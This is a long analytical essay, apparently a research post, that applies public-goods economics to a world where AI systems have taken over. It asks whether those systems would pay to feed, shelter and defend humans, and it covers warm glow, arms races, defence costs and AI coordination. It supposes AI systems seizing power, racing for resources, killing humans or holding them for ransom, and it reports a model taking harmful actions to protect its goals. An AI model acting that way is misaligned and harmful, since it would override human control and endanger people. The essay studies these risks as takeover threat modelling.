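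If both systems follow the same rule, each builds only when its value is above 2. For a system whose value is exactly 2, building is worth 2 − 1 = 1, and waiting is also worth 1 because there is a 50% chance that the other will build. Neither system builds if both values are below 2, which happens 25% of the time. But both values are below the cost of the refuge only 6% of the time. In the other 19% of cases, humans die even though at least one system would have saved them if it had known that the other wouldn't.

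When no system has enough resources to keep humanity alive by itself, the most powerful one may still influence what the others support. In *Pro-Rich and Progressive*, Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues gave groups of four people a choice of projects, each of which needed 132 tokens from the group to succeed. In some groups, members had between 34 and 76 tokens each, and each had a different favourite project. These groups tended to fund the richest member's favourite, even when that person hadn't contributed the most at first. The researchers think people chose it because they expected everyone else to choose it. Richer members also contributed more.

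AI systems with different ideas of a good life for humans might likewise settle on the version the most powerful contributor prefers. If a single system provides all the resources, it doesn't need the others to agree. In the example with A, B and C, B decides whether humans get a shelter, a simulation or something better, and C's preferences have no effect unless C is willing to add to what B provides.

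## Does it matter why an AI system cares?

In the example with A, B and C, A and C spend nothing on humans because B already spends enough. That result assumes all three care only whether humans live, no matter who provides for them. Economists call this pure altruism. An AI system might instead care about its own part in keeping humans alive, and then it could go on contributing after others had given enough.

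### What a system gives when others pay

One motive for giving is warm glow, the satisfaction people get from giving itself, apart from what the gift achieves. Andreoni added it to the standard model of giving in 1989. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), he argued that a mixture of altruism and warm glow fits how people actually give better than pure altruism does.

Let x be what a system keeps for itself, g what it gives to humans, and G what all the systems give in total.

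- A pure altruist ranks outcomes by U(x, G). Its own gift matters only because it adds to the total.
- A system with only warm glow ranks outcomes by U(x, g), so the gifts of others make no difference to it.
- An impure altruist ranks outcomes by U(x, G, g), because it cares about both the total and its own gift.

Crowding out happens when one party's giving reduces another's. To see how much of it each motive produces, suppose a system with resources w ranks outcomes by

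(1 − a − b) ln(x) + a ln(G) + b ln(g),

where a is the weight on the total and b the weight on its own giving. If b is zero, this is the pure altruist of the earlier sections, which cuts its gift by almost a whole unit for every unit that others give. If a is zero, the system always gives bw. If both are positive, it gives until

(1 − a − b)/x = a/G + b/g.

When others give more, G rises and a/G shrinks towards zero, so altruism gradually stops affecting the decision. The term b/g doesn't depend on what others give, so warm glow keeps the system giving. With n equal systems and small weights, each gives about (a/n + b)w. Dividing resources among more systems therefore reduces the effect of altruism but not of warm glow.

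The table uses the earlier example of a thousand systems, each with a trillion units of resources, where keeping humans alive takes 100,000 units.

| Motive | One system's gift if no others give | Its gift if others give 100,000 units | Total from a thousand such systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruism (a = 10⁻⁹) | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Warm glow (b = 10⁻¹⁰) | 100 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Both | 1,100 | 101 | 101,000 |

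The warm-glow motive here is only a tenth as strong as the altruistic one, but it leads to a hundred times as much giving, just enough to keep humans alive.

Agent-relative concern, which is concern about one's own actions, can also take the form of a rule, such as "do not kill" or "look after the humans I serve". A system with such a rule chooses the action it most prefers among those the rule allows. It follows the rule whether or not other systems are generous.

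### How much people cut back

Experiments on crowding out often use a tax. If a government takes a dollar from a pure altruist and gives it to a cause the altruist already supports, the altruist gives a dollar less and the total stays the same. Someone who also gets a warm glow from giving cuts back by less than a dollar.

In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni (1993) had students play in groups of three. Each had seven tokens and could put any number into a shared investment. In equilibrium each would put in three, although the group would do best if each put in six. Other groups played the same game with a "tax" that forced everyone to put in at least two tokens. Under complete crowding out, the average contribution, including the tax, would have been the same in both games, but it was 2.78 tokens without the tax and 3.35 with it. Voluntary contributions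 therefore fell by 71.5% of the tax, or by 84% in the last round before the groups changed. Two further versions of the game ruled out the layout of the payoff table as the explanation for the difference between the taxed and untaxed groups.

Warm glow could explain why crowding out was incomplete, but so could fear of exploitation. Because of the tax, each student knew that the other two would put in at least two tokens, which may have made it feel safer to be generous. The students also profited from the investment, so the experiment did not measure concern for anyone outside the group.

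Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) studied a situation closer to that of AI systems supporting humans in *Why Do People Give?*. They paired each of 85 students with a real child whose home had suffered serious fire damage. The student received $40 or $46 and could give any of it towards books for the child. A foundation gave a fixed amount, between $4 and $34. Nobody else was providing books. Each student made six decisions with different amounts, and the researchers carried out one.

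When the foundation gave little, moving $6 from the student to the foundation's gift reduced the student's own gift by 97% of that amount, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 100% that pure altruism predicts. When the foundation gave a lot, the reduction was 82%. The equation predicts this drop for a mixture of motives, because altruism matters less at the margin once others have given more. The evidence that crowding out declined is fairly weak, though (p = 0.07).

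The researchers used the same formula as above to estimate the two weights, and found 0.594 for altruism and only 0.021 for warm glow. Individually, about 44% of the students behaved as pure altruists, 39% had both motives, and 9% had only warm glow. (The rest mostly gave everything or nothing, which doesn't reveal their motive.)

Donations to large charities look very different. Ribar and Wilhelm (2002), in *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*, studied 125 American international relief and development organisations from 1986 to 1992. They estimated that an extra dollar of government funding reduced private donations by about 13 cents, and by 23 cents at most. The true figure could be higher if, for example, charities sought more money from governments and private donors at the same time, though the researchers controlled for many such influences. Donors may also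 not have known what the government gave, but Ribar and Wilhelm thought donors would have to be implausibly ignorant for this to hide a dollar-for-dollar reduction.

They argue that the laboratory and charity data can both be right, because the laboratory groups were tiny. In their worked example, every donor gives altruism nine times the weight of warm glow. Crowding out falls from 70% with one donor to 37% with ten, 15% with 50 and 9% with 100. The donors' motives don't change, but in a large group the cause already has so much money that only warm glow still affects what each person gives.

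This makes weak warm glow more important for AI systems than the experiment with the children might suggest. Suppose the thousand systems had an altruism weight of one in a billion and the same ratio of warm glow to altruism as those students. They would give about 36,000 units in total, over a third of what humans need, compared with 1% if they were pure altruists. We have no particular reason to expect AI systems to share the students' ratio, but the calculation shows that even a little warm glow can matter.

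### Warm glow that runs out

Not every kind of pleasure in giving has this effect. Ribar and Wilhelm also consider donors who count their own gift twice, once as part of the total and once as their own. In the notation above, such a system ranks outcomes by (1 − a) ln(x) + a ln(G + g). It keeps giving after a pure altruist would stop, but it too stops once the others have given about 2aw. A thousand of these systems would give just under 2,000 units in total, which is too little to keep humans alive.

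*Andreoni–McGuire algorithm and the limits of warm-glow giving* (Yildirim, 2014) generalised this contrast by extending the method that ranks parties by the amount at which they would stop contributing. For some people that amount is finite, because some concern for the cause always influences their giving. Crowding out is complete in a very large group if everyone is like this, but zero if a non-negligible fraction would never stop. An earlier version (2013) adds that in a large group only the people who never stop contribute.

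A minority of the systems could therefore be enough. If ten of the thousand had a warm-glow weight of one in 100 million, each would give 10,000 units, and together they would provide the full amount needed. The other 990 would give nothing if they were pure altruists with a weight of one in a billion.

### Gifts that don't add up to survival

A system that gives only for the warm glow doesn't care whether its gift works. Ottoni-Wilhelm and his co-authors describe a donor who feels guilty unless they give away a certain percentage of their income. The donation relieves the guilt whether a child gets cheap paperbacks or colourful hardbacks. Ribar and Wilhelm note that a donor who gives purely for the joy of it wouldn't care how much a charity spends on fundraising and administration.

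In the table, the thousand systems motivated only by warm glow give exactly the 100,000 units that humans need. But if humans need one large refuge, and each system spends its 100 units on its own small shelter, there may be a thousand shelters without a working air supply. The systems might also spend the units on memorials to humanity, if that gave them the same satisfaction.

A little altruism could solve this problem. An impure altruist that has decided to give 101 units would rather spend them where they do humans the most good, even if its altruism is far too weak to make it give more. Warm glow would then determine how much the systems give, while altruism would determine how they spend it. This works only if a system gets as much satisfaction from paying for part of a shared refuge as from building something of its own.

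### A rule against killing

A rule against killing prevents one kind of failure that pure altruism allows. A pure altruist may take humans' land if it expects another system to kill them anyway, but a system that refuses to kill would hold back regardless of what it expects others to do. If every system has this rule, humans are safe from deliberate killing, and no system has to trust the others.

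But the rule doesn't require a system to rescue anyone. If one system without the rule set out to kill everyone, the others could obey it without building a refuge, sharing their energy or fighting that system. A very strict rule could even prevent them from defending humanity, if any effective defence risked killing some people.

It also matters what counts as killing. If the combined industry of many systems overheats Earth, humans would die even if any one system shut down. A rule against single-handedly causing deaths would then permit what all of them were doing. A rule against taking part in something that kills people would forbid it, but would be much more demanding, because a system would have to slow its industry even when this saved nobody.

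### Looking after particular humans

An AI system might feel responsible only for certain people, such as those it used to work for. Their survival is then close to a private good. Other systems have no reason to provide for them, so the responsible system can't free ride.

This could save many people whom general concern would not. Suppose each of the thousand systems would provide up to 1,000 units to save 5 million people of its own. If the units needed are proportional to the number of people, each group needs about 63. Each system therefore provides them, and 5 billion people live, although no system would have provided the 100,000 units needed for all 8 billion. The other 3 billion have no protector and may die. The protectors might also compete with one another for land, or take it from people whom no system protects.

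Meeting some needs would still be a public good for the systems protecting people. If one system kept Earth's climate livable for its own 5 million people, it would also keep it livable for everyone else's, so systems would again free ride on each other's efforts.

It is also unclear how such loyalty would survive in this scenario, where the systems have already seized power against their developers' intentions. Their sense of duty to the people they served would have to last through a takeover that it failed to prevent. That is possible if a system thinks it can look after people better by ruling them, but this loyalty might not include respect for what people want.

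### Do language models follow rules or weigh outcomes?

Consequentialists judge actions by their results, while deontologists judge them by moral rules. Pure altruism is consequentialist, and a refusal to kill is deontological. Current language models show signs of both kinds of concern.

In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 90 moral dilemmas. When the models weren't told which values to put first, nine behaved most like someone who puts avoiding direct harm above reducing total harm. All ten would usually pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. When the only way to save the five was to push a person off a footbridge, nine mostly did nothing, even when told to minimise the number of people harmed. Most models also let five patients die rather than kill a healthy person for their organs.

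These models show restraint without rescue, as we would expect if they followed a rule against killing. Their willingness to pull the lever is less reassuring, because it suggests they are less restrained when a death is indirect, as deaths from industrial heat would be. But they accepted the indirect death to save five people, not to gain resources. None of the ten was a frontier model. Singh and his co-authors also suspect that safety training taught the models to avoid answers that look harmful rather than to apply a principle.

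Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, studied the reasons models gave in 640 dilemmas where a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. Models that reasoned before deciding relied more on rules, while models that explained a decision afterwards relied more on outcomes. More capable models appealed more to outcomes when the groups differed in size, and more to rules when the groups were the same size. But these were rules such as treating people equally or protecting the vulnerable. A rule against killing could not settle these cases, because somebody would die either way.

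A rule protects humans only if it holds when a lot is at stake. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested this with one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had to either do something harmful or lose a goal. The model's judgments in separate comparisons were used to score how important each goal was and how severe each harm was. Adding the two scores together explained over half the variation in its choices on new combinations of goals and harms. A more important goal pushed the model towards harm by about the same amount whatever the harm was, so the model seems to weigh harm against its goal instead of ruling harm out. An AI system that could gain galaxies by harming humans might therefore accept the harm.

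Discussion between AI systems may weaken restraint further. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), copies of the same model discussed dilemmas in pairs or threes for six rounds. All six models tested rated directly harming one person to benefit others as more acceptable after discussion than when judging alone, although for GPT-4.1 the change was significant only in threes. Judgments about indirect harm did not change significantly. Human groups shift in the same direction because they pay more attention to outcomes, whereas the models showed either less sensitivity to moral rules or more impartiality between people. Less sensitivity to rules would be bad for humans whose safety depended on a rule against killing.

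There is much less evidence on whether models give less when others give more. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), versions of Claude, Mistral and ChatGPT played a public goods game for ten rounds. Cooperation started at roughly 40–60% and then declined. The researchers suggest that when one model free-rode early on, the others became more pessimistic, especially when the game was played in Vietnamese. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, become free riders in such games.

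A pure altruist would give more when others gave less, and a system motivated only by warm glow would not react at all. Models that contribute less after another player free rides fit neither description, and look more like people who cooperate only as long as others do. But players in these games share in what the group produces, so a model may be maximising its own score, and its choices reveal little about concern for anyone else. A better test would copy the experiment with the children by giving a model a budget, telling it how much other models had already given to a person in need, and checking whether it gave less when they had given more. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

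## What would it cost to protect humans from other AI systems?

Whatever an AI system's reasons for feeding and housing humans, they survive only as long as no other system kills them or takes what they need. Preventing that has a separate cost, the defence cost, which depends on how much other systems would gain by getting rid of humans. That gain could be far larger than the sustaining cost.

So far, the systems' efforts have all worked towards the same end. In a conflict, as Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) define it in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, each party's costly efforts work against another's. They argue that the resulting losses are considerably larger than the inefficiencies economists usually measure.

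### When an attack stops paying

Suppose a protector spends d on defending humans. An attacker sees this, spends s, and wins with probability s/(s + d). If winning is worth V to the attacker, its expected gain is

Vs/(s + d) − s.

The attacker gains by spending more as long as an extra unit adds more than one unit to the expected prize, which means as long as Vd/(s + d)² is greater than 1. Its best choice is therefore

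s = √(Vd) − d,

or nothing, if that is negative. Once d reaches V, the attacker does best to stay at home.

| Protector spends | Attacker's best reply | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of V | 9% of V | 90% |
| 25% of V | 25% of V | 50% |
| 81% of V | 9% of V | 10% |
| V or more | nothing | no attack |

So making humans safe takes resources worth about V. If several systems might attack separately, the same defences deter all of them, and V is the most that any one of them would gain. V doesn't depend on how much humans eat. Human bodies burn about four millionths of the energy in the sunlight that reaches Earth, but if a rival wants all that sunlight, the defences must be worth as much as the sunlight, over 200,000 times what the bodies burn.

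The protector may not care enough to spend V. Let v be the most it would give up to keep humans alive. If it spends d, humans survive with probability √(d/V), so it chooses d to maximize v√(d/V) − d. It spends the full V, which guarantees survival, only if v is at least 2V. Otherwise it spends v²/4V, and humans survive with probability v/2V. Humans therefore have a 50% chance of surviving if the protector values them as much as the attacker values their removal, and a 5% chance if it values them a tenth as much.

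### The prize before and after expansion into space

Christiano guesses that killing humans would add between a billionth and a trillionth to AI systems' resources, which can serve as an estimate of V once the systems have spread widely through space. At the high end, V is a billionth. In the earlier example, system B owns 1% of everything and would give up a hundred-millionth of all resources to keep humans alive. That is ten times V, so B deters any attack, using a ten-millionth of what it owns. If B disappeared and C took over, C would give up only about a billionth of all resources. That was plenty for feeding humans, but it would give them only about an even chance against an attacker.

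An attacker has much more to gain before the systems leave Earth, because seizing the land, power stations and mines that humans use can help it grow faster than its rivals. Suppose that this would eventually bring the attacker an extra 10% of all resources. Even if B used everything it had to protect humans, they would have only a 32% chance of survival. With only slight concern for humans, B would use far less, and their chance would be one in 20 million.

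B cares about humans the same amount in both cases. That concern would easily protect humans in a settled galaxy, but it would do almost nothing to protect them during the scramble for Earth, which they have to survive first.

### Races between AI systems

Christiano considered conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, ahead of indifference. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argued that AI systems at war with one another might have to develop fast or seize resources from humans to win. Developing a couple of days faster barely increases the systems' total resources, but it can greatly increase one system's share.

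Suppose two equal systems each double their industry every ten days, and the future is divided in proportion to their industry when the race ends. If both pause for three days to spare humans, they lose about one part in 600 billion of the galaxies within reach, by Ord's figures. If only one pauses for three days, its share falls from 50% to 45%. If it pauses alone for a month, its share falls to 11%. A system would have to care about humans a great deal to accept either loss from pausing alone.

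Both systems might gladly pause together. Without an agreement, though, each does better by carrying on, whether or not the other pauses.

Greenblatt's case for slight concern makes an exception for uncoordinated industrial races. He adds in the Redwood Research essay that if even some systems want fast expansion, it will happen unless the systems coordinate or the others actively fight to stop it. He also expects more deaths if there are many rogue AI systems, because one of them is then more likely to benefit from mass killing, for instance through a pandemic. Leaving aside worlds where industry kills everyone, he guesses that the struggle for power would kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

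Soares disagreed with Christiano about how long such a struggle would last. He didn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thought a single AI system could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily. If so, the race would be short, and everything afterward would depend on the winning system's preferences. Another participant thought several competing groups were plausible, and compared them to the colonial powers, which fought one another constantly while they conquered everyone else. That participant expected the AI systems to make peace eventually, though peace treaties between empires did little for the people living in the colonies.

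A race could ruin Earth even if the systems cared a lot about humans. In a simple model, two systems each give 90% of their weight to human welfare and 10% to control of resources, and either can make Earth unlivable by racing. If both hold back, each scores 0.9 for human welfare and 0.05 for its half of the resources. A system that races alone gets all the resources but scores only 0.1, so neither has a reason to race if it expects the other to hold back. But if one is sure that the other will race, humans are lost either way, and racing scores 0.05 instead of nothing. Both holding back and both racing are therefore equilibria.

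Both systems racing is not very likely, at least with these numbers. Each does better to hold back if it sees more than about a 6% chance that the other will too. Two such systems would race only if each were almost certain that the other would, or if they had a habit of competing that they couldn't drop. With only slight concern for humans, however, holding back isn't an equilibrium, because a system that races alone gains half the universe.

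### Does attack or defence have the advantage?

The simple contest assumes that a unit of resources is equally effective in attack and defence. Grossman's *The Creation of Effective Property Rights* adds a parameter, θ, for how effective attack is relative to defence. The attacker then wins with probability θs/(θs + d), and the defence needed to deter it becomes θV. If defence is a hundred times as effective as attack, protecting humans takes resources equal to a hundredth of the prize.

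The protector must put its defences in place before the attacker decides what to do, and must be unable to withdraw them. When both sides choose at the same time in Grossman's model, the defender keeps a fraction 1/(1 + θ) of its property, so even a tenfold advantage leaves it with only 91%. A household can live with losing 9% of its belongings, but a 9% chance of being overrun would be a disaster for humanity.

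Grossman and Kim's *Swords or Plowshares?* (1995) distinguishes fortifications from offensive weapons and examines the conditions under which nobody buys offensive weapons and all property is secure. The distinction matters for an AI system protecting humans, because its rivals have to guess what its forces are for. Trager's *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) describes how a state that arms to protect itself can alarm its neighbours, who may then attack out of fear. The usual view is that this danger is greatest when attack has the advantage. An AI system that builds a large army to protect humans could provoke the war it was trying to prevent, whereas a thick shield around a refuge threatens nobody.

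Attacks may also have a fixed cost, such as the loss of trading partners or the risk of a wider war. If that cost is k and the prize is V, the protector only has to push the attacker's expected gain below k, which takes defences of (√V − √k)². A fixed cost of a quarter of the prize cuts the necessary defences to a quarter of what they would otherwise be. A protector could try to raise k by threatening revenge, but a system that cares only whether humans live would have no reason to carry out the threat once they were dead.

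Humans are hard to defend because they need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures all at once, and an attacker can choose which of these to go after. The weakest-link rule therefore applies again, this time with an attacker looking for the weakest link. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) studies a defender that must hold every front against an attacker that needs to break through only one. With many fronts, the defender's expected payoff falls to zero even if it has the advantage on each of them, and it sometimes surrenders without a fight. In the simple contest, ten such fronts need defences worth V each, or 10V in all.

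Dividing humans among several protectors can create a similar problem. *Alliances in Defense against an Opportunistic Opponent* (Deck, Foster and Song, 2012) models an attacker that looks at two targets and concentrates on one. The attacker should pick the weaker target, so each defender tries to be better defended than the other, and this arms race uses up most of the value of what they are defending. The defenders do better on average in an alliance, even though a successful attack is then more likely in theory. AI systems that each looked after their own few million people could end up in a similar arms race, each adding defenses because the others did, with the least protected group as the victims.

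Nobody knows what θ would be for fights between superintelligent systems, and it could easily differ between a laser, a virus and hostile software. θ is probably the largest uncertainty in the calculation.

### Are guards cheap?

The reply to Soares about giving every human several superintelligent police officers, by contrast, suggests that protection could take few resources. According to that reply, the guards could also run the humans' habitat and would only need to copy the "impregnable" technology found everywhere else in an AI society.

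The energy figure is reasonable. A human brain runs on 20 watts, as 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* points out. If an AI guard also ran on 20 watts, five guards would use 100 watts, the same as the body of the person they guarded. Five guards for every person would use 800 gigawatts in total.

But the reply addressed Soares's worry that humans might build another superintelligence. Five guards per person seems ample for watching people who have no power. By contrast, a rival AI system with a tenth of the sunlight that reaches Earth could run about 100,000 brain-sized minds for every living human. If it valued Earth at all the sunlight the planet receives, and the guards' 800 gigawatts were the only defence, humans would have a 0.2% chance in the simple contest. For five guards per person to deter such a rival, defence would have to be over 200,000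 times as effective as attack.

Using the word "impregnable" assumes something like that, which isn't absurd, because people rely on cheap protection all the time. Grossman says that locking their doors is probably the most important thing people do to secure their property, and a lock costs far less than what is in the house. He gives several reasons why property can be safe without heavy defences. One is that laws, or informal respect for others' property, add to the protection the owner pays for. If they add enough relative to the value of the property, nobody attacks, even when the owner spends nothing on defence.

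AI systems might create such protection for their own benefit. In *Contributing to public defense in a contest model*, Bose (2016) analyses a model in which two parties can fund a public defender that helps whichever of them is attacked. Two equal parties without a defender each put a quarter of the world's resources into arms, so half of those resources are wasted. Funding a defender lets them keep the peace using a total of one ninth. The arrangement survives a lot of inequality, but it breaks down when the richer party owns more than about 91% of the resources, because that party would then rather fight than fund the defender.

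If AI systems had such a defender, it might protect humans at little extra cost. The AI systems would first have to include humans, or the land humans live on, in what it protects. Humans would have no say in this because they contribute nothing to the fund. An AI system that cared about humans could register their habitat as its own property, which might be enough to bring it under the defender's protection.

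### Attackers that want humans dead

An attacker may want humans dead even if it has no use for their land. V is then the amount of resources the attacker would give up to kill them, and it doesn't shrink as a share of the attacker's resources when the systems reach other stars. If a system with 60% of all resources would spend a billionth of its share on killing humans, the protector needs defences worth six ten-billionths of all resources. If the attacker would spend a thousandth, the protector needs 0.06% of all resources, and slight concern is not nearly enough.

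Several such attackers would be less dangerous than you might expect, because they would have a free-rider problem too. Humanity's death would satisfy all of them, whichever one caused it, so each has a reason to leave the attack to the others. The protector has to deter only the attacker that most wants humans dead, unless the attackers pool their resources, in which case it has to deter a group with the combined motivation of all its members.

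An attacker could also threaten humans without hating them. Greenblatt mentions threats as one motive an AI system might have for killing people or doing something as bad to them. If B would give up v to save humans, a rival could seize them and demand a ransom of up to v, so B's concern for humans makes them worth capturing. A rival that expected to collect the full ransom would value capturing them at v. B fully protects humans only when v is at least twice the value of capturing them, so it would leave them partly exposed. B might do better to convince its rivals that it would never meet a ransom demand.

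Having more than one refuge helps against an attacker that wants every human dead. Suppose there are two, and the protector spends an eighth of V on each. The attacker's best plan is to match that spending at both. This uses a quarter of V and gives it a one-in-four chance of destroying both refuges, so it only breaks even. The protector therefore needs to spend a quarter of V, instead of V for a single refuge. With ten equal refuges, it needs to spend about 4% of V in total. This works only if each refuge could keep humanity going by itself and the attacker has no weapon that works on all of them at once, such as a pandemic that visitors carry between them. Spreading people out would save nothing against an attacker that just wanted the land, because it would gain from each refuge it took.

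### Moving humans out of the way

If a rival would attack humans to take Earth, the obvious way to reduce what it gains is to move the humans elsewhere. A shelter for them that used a hundred times as much energy as their bodies would still use only about 1/2,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth. A rival that wants energy would gain about 1/2,000 as much by destroying the shelter as by taking Earth, and the defences could be smaller by the same factor.

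Moving humanity into space would take a lot of energy at first. Lifting 8 billion people out of Earth's gravity would take at least as much energy as humanity now uses in two weeks, and adding ten tonnes of habitat per person would raise that to about eight years' worth. A system that captured all the sunlight reaching Earth would collect that much in eight hours. But humans need to get out of the way during the race, when no system has that much energy to spare, so an early refuge would probably have to be underground or somewhere else on Earth that nobody wants yet. If AI industry really did double every ten days, a shelter that initially took 1% of a system's resources would take less than a hundred-thousandth of them after four months.

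Humans might be safest inside the protector's own territory. An AI system with rivals has to defend its factories and computers anyway. In the simple contest, its defences must be worth as much as everything an attacker could take from it. Moving a human habitat behind those defences adds only the habitat's worth to that total, so the extra defence needs to be worth only about as much as the habitat. Defending humans would then no longer take vastly more resources than feeding them. This is the most hopeful reading of the argument that guarding humans takes few resources, and it doesn't need defence to be 200,000 times as effective as attack.

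This arrangement does make humans' survival depend on one system's. If the protector loses a war, they probably die with it, and even if it wins, an attack that only damages a data centre could kill everyone in a nearby habitat. Scans of people's brains would be much easier to protect, because the protector could hide copies in thousands of places. But the protector would still have to keep a habitat with breathable air safe until the fighting stopped for anyone who didn't accept a scan as survival.

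## Could AI systems agree to share the cost?

In many of the earlier examples, humans die because AI systems decide separately. A thousand systems that would together give ten times what humans need end up giving only 1% of what humans need, and two rivals carry on even though they would gladly pause together. Some writers expect capable AI systems to avoid these outcomes because they could make promises that others can check. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, argued in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AI systems will probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, for example by merging into one agent.

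### Programs that read each other

Suppose two AI systems can each contribute 3 units towards a habitat for humans, and every contribution improves the habitat by an amount worth 2 units to each of them.

| | B pays | B doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | each gains 1 | A loses 1, B gains 2 |
| A doesn't pay | A gains 2, B loses 1 | neither gains anything |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 unit if it doesn't pay, and the same goes for B. So neither pays.

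In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a solution he called program equilibrium. Each party hands its decision to a program, and each program can read the other before acting. One such program contributes only if the other program is an exact copy of itself. If both systems submit it, both contribute and each gains 1. This is an equilibrium because if one system switched to a program that doesn't contribute, the other's program wouldn't contribute either, and the system that switched would gain nothing.

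Requiring an exact copy is fragile, since one changed character would end the cooperation. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study a sturdier program, which contributes only if it finds a proof, within a set length, that the other program will contribute. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that two such programs both contribute if the permitted length is large enough, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. Their argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic that says if you can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, you can prove the statement itself. The programs are designed so that if a short proof of "both contribute" exists, both do contribute, and by the theorem, such a proof exists.

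Reading each other's code makes sharing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two programs that always refuse are still in equilibrium. But in simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, eight programs competed and the higher-scoring ones became more common. When the programs could read each other's code fully, every run with these eight ended in complete cooperation.

### Merging, successors and contracts

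AI systems could also stop being separate. Suppose n systems with equal resources w merge into one agent that maximises the average of their values. System i ranks outcomes by (1 − aᵢ) ln(xᵢ) + aᵢ ln(G), where xᵢ is what its own projects get, G is what humans get, and aᵢ is the weight it gives to humans. The merged agent divides the total, nw, so that one more unit would add the same value anywhere:

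(1 − a₁)/x₁ = … = (1 − aₙ)/xₙ = (a₁ + … + aₙ)/G.

The numerators add up to n and the denominators to nw, so each fraction equals 1/w. Humans therefore get

G = (a₁ + … + aₙ)w = ā × nw,

where ā is the average weight. The merged agent gives humans the average weight and applies it to everyone's resources, which removes the factor-of-n shortfall. In the thousand-system example, humans get a million units instead of 1,000.

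Merging adds much less when one system already cares far more than the others. If influence in the merger followed power, systems A, B and C from the earlier example would spend about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ of all resources on humans, compared with the 10⁻⁸ that B spends alone. Averaging the systems' values would also include any ill will toward humans, so a single system among a thousand that gave human survival a weight of minus one in a million would cancel the slight concern of all the others.

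Systems that can't combine their minds might build a successor instead. The LessWrong post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes rivals designing a new agent whose values are a weighted sum of theirs and handing it all their resources. Each builder would be tempted to sabotage the design in its own favour. The post argues in response that humans sometimes manage joint projects such as treaties, and that cryptography might let each party approve the successor only if it has the agreed values. The result for humans would be the same as a merger with those weights.

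A less drastic option is an assurance contract, which binds its signers only if enough parties sign. In the thousand-system example, a contract could take each system's share of 100 units once all thousand had signed. People need courts to enforce such contracts, but AI systems could write them into programs that contribute once they have verified that the other 999 will contribute.

### Free riding on the agreement

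Each of these arrangements needs parties to join it. According to the Coase theorem, parties who can bargain and enforce agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (2000) pointed out that if bargaining is really voluntary, each party first decides by itself whether to take part, and only those that join then bargain with one another.

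Suppose five AI systems each value human survival at 4 units, and a refuge costs 10. If the refuge is worth more in total to the systems that join than it costs, they will build it and split the cost equally.

| Systems that join | Refuge | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | not built | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | built | 0.67 | 4 |
| 4 | built | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 | built | 2 | – |

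If all five join, each gains 2. But any of them could gain 4 by staying out, because the other four would still build the refuge. With four members, each would still do better by leaving. With three, nobody leaves, because the remaining two would not build it. So in one equilibrium exactly three systems join and humans live, and in another no system joins.

The systems also have to agree on which three will pay. If they can't, and all are equally likely to join, each joins with 27% probability in equilibrium, and three or more join only 13% of the time. Humans then usually die, even though the systems together value the refuge at twice its cost and bargaining is free. If joining takes even 0.04 units of effort, or 1% of the refuge's value to each system, this equilibrium disappears too, and identical systems that behave alike never join.

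Dixit and Olson found that outcomes in their model ranged from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and that the fully efficient outcome disappeared with even very small transaction costs. When people played the game in an experiment by Hong and Lim (2016), they fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicts, particularly with more players.

A party can gain more by staying out of an agreement than by joining it, even when members can exclude outsiders from the good they buy. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives an example in which two families on an island would each gain 8 by buying a good electricity cable together. If one family refuses to take part, the other buys a cheaper cable and then sells access to the family that refused, which gains 10. An AI system that wanted humans to live would find it even easier to benefit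 without joining, because nobody could charge it for their survival.

The conclusion depends on "voluntary" meaning that a party can commit to ignoring offers for as long as it likes, as Ellingsen and Paltseva explain. If somebody can always make an offer before anyone walks away, bargaining between two parties is efficient. Being able to read each other's code doesn't determine which of these situations AI systems would be in, because a program that can prove it will contribute if others do can also prove that it will never contribute.

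### What treaties between countries achieve

Like countries negotiating a treaty, AI systems that have taken over would have no court above them to enforce an agreement. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett used two models to analyse treaties that no third party can enforce, and he found in both that such treaties can achieve little.

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives an example with five countries. A country that cooperates loses 4 and gives every country, including itself, 3. If all five cooperate, each gains 11. But only two sign a treaty to cooperate, gaining 2 each, while the three outsiders gain 6 each. A third country stays out because it would gain only 5 by signing, instead of 6. Neither of the two signers leaves, because the other would then stop cooperating as well.

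In this model, the number of signers is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit it gives each country. If 150 countries face a cost of 149 and a benefit of 1, all 150 sign, but each gains only 1. The most countries therefore sign when they have the least to gain. A clause that cancels the treaty unless everyone signs doesn't solve this, because if one country refuses, the others may do better by agreeing on a new treaty without it. A country that foresees this has no reason to sign.

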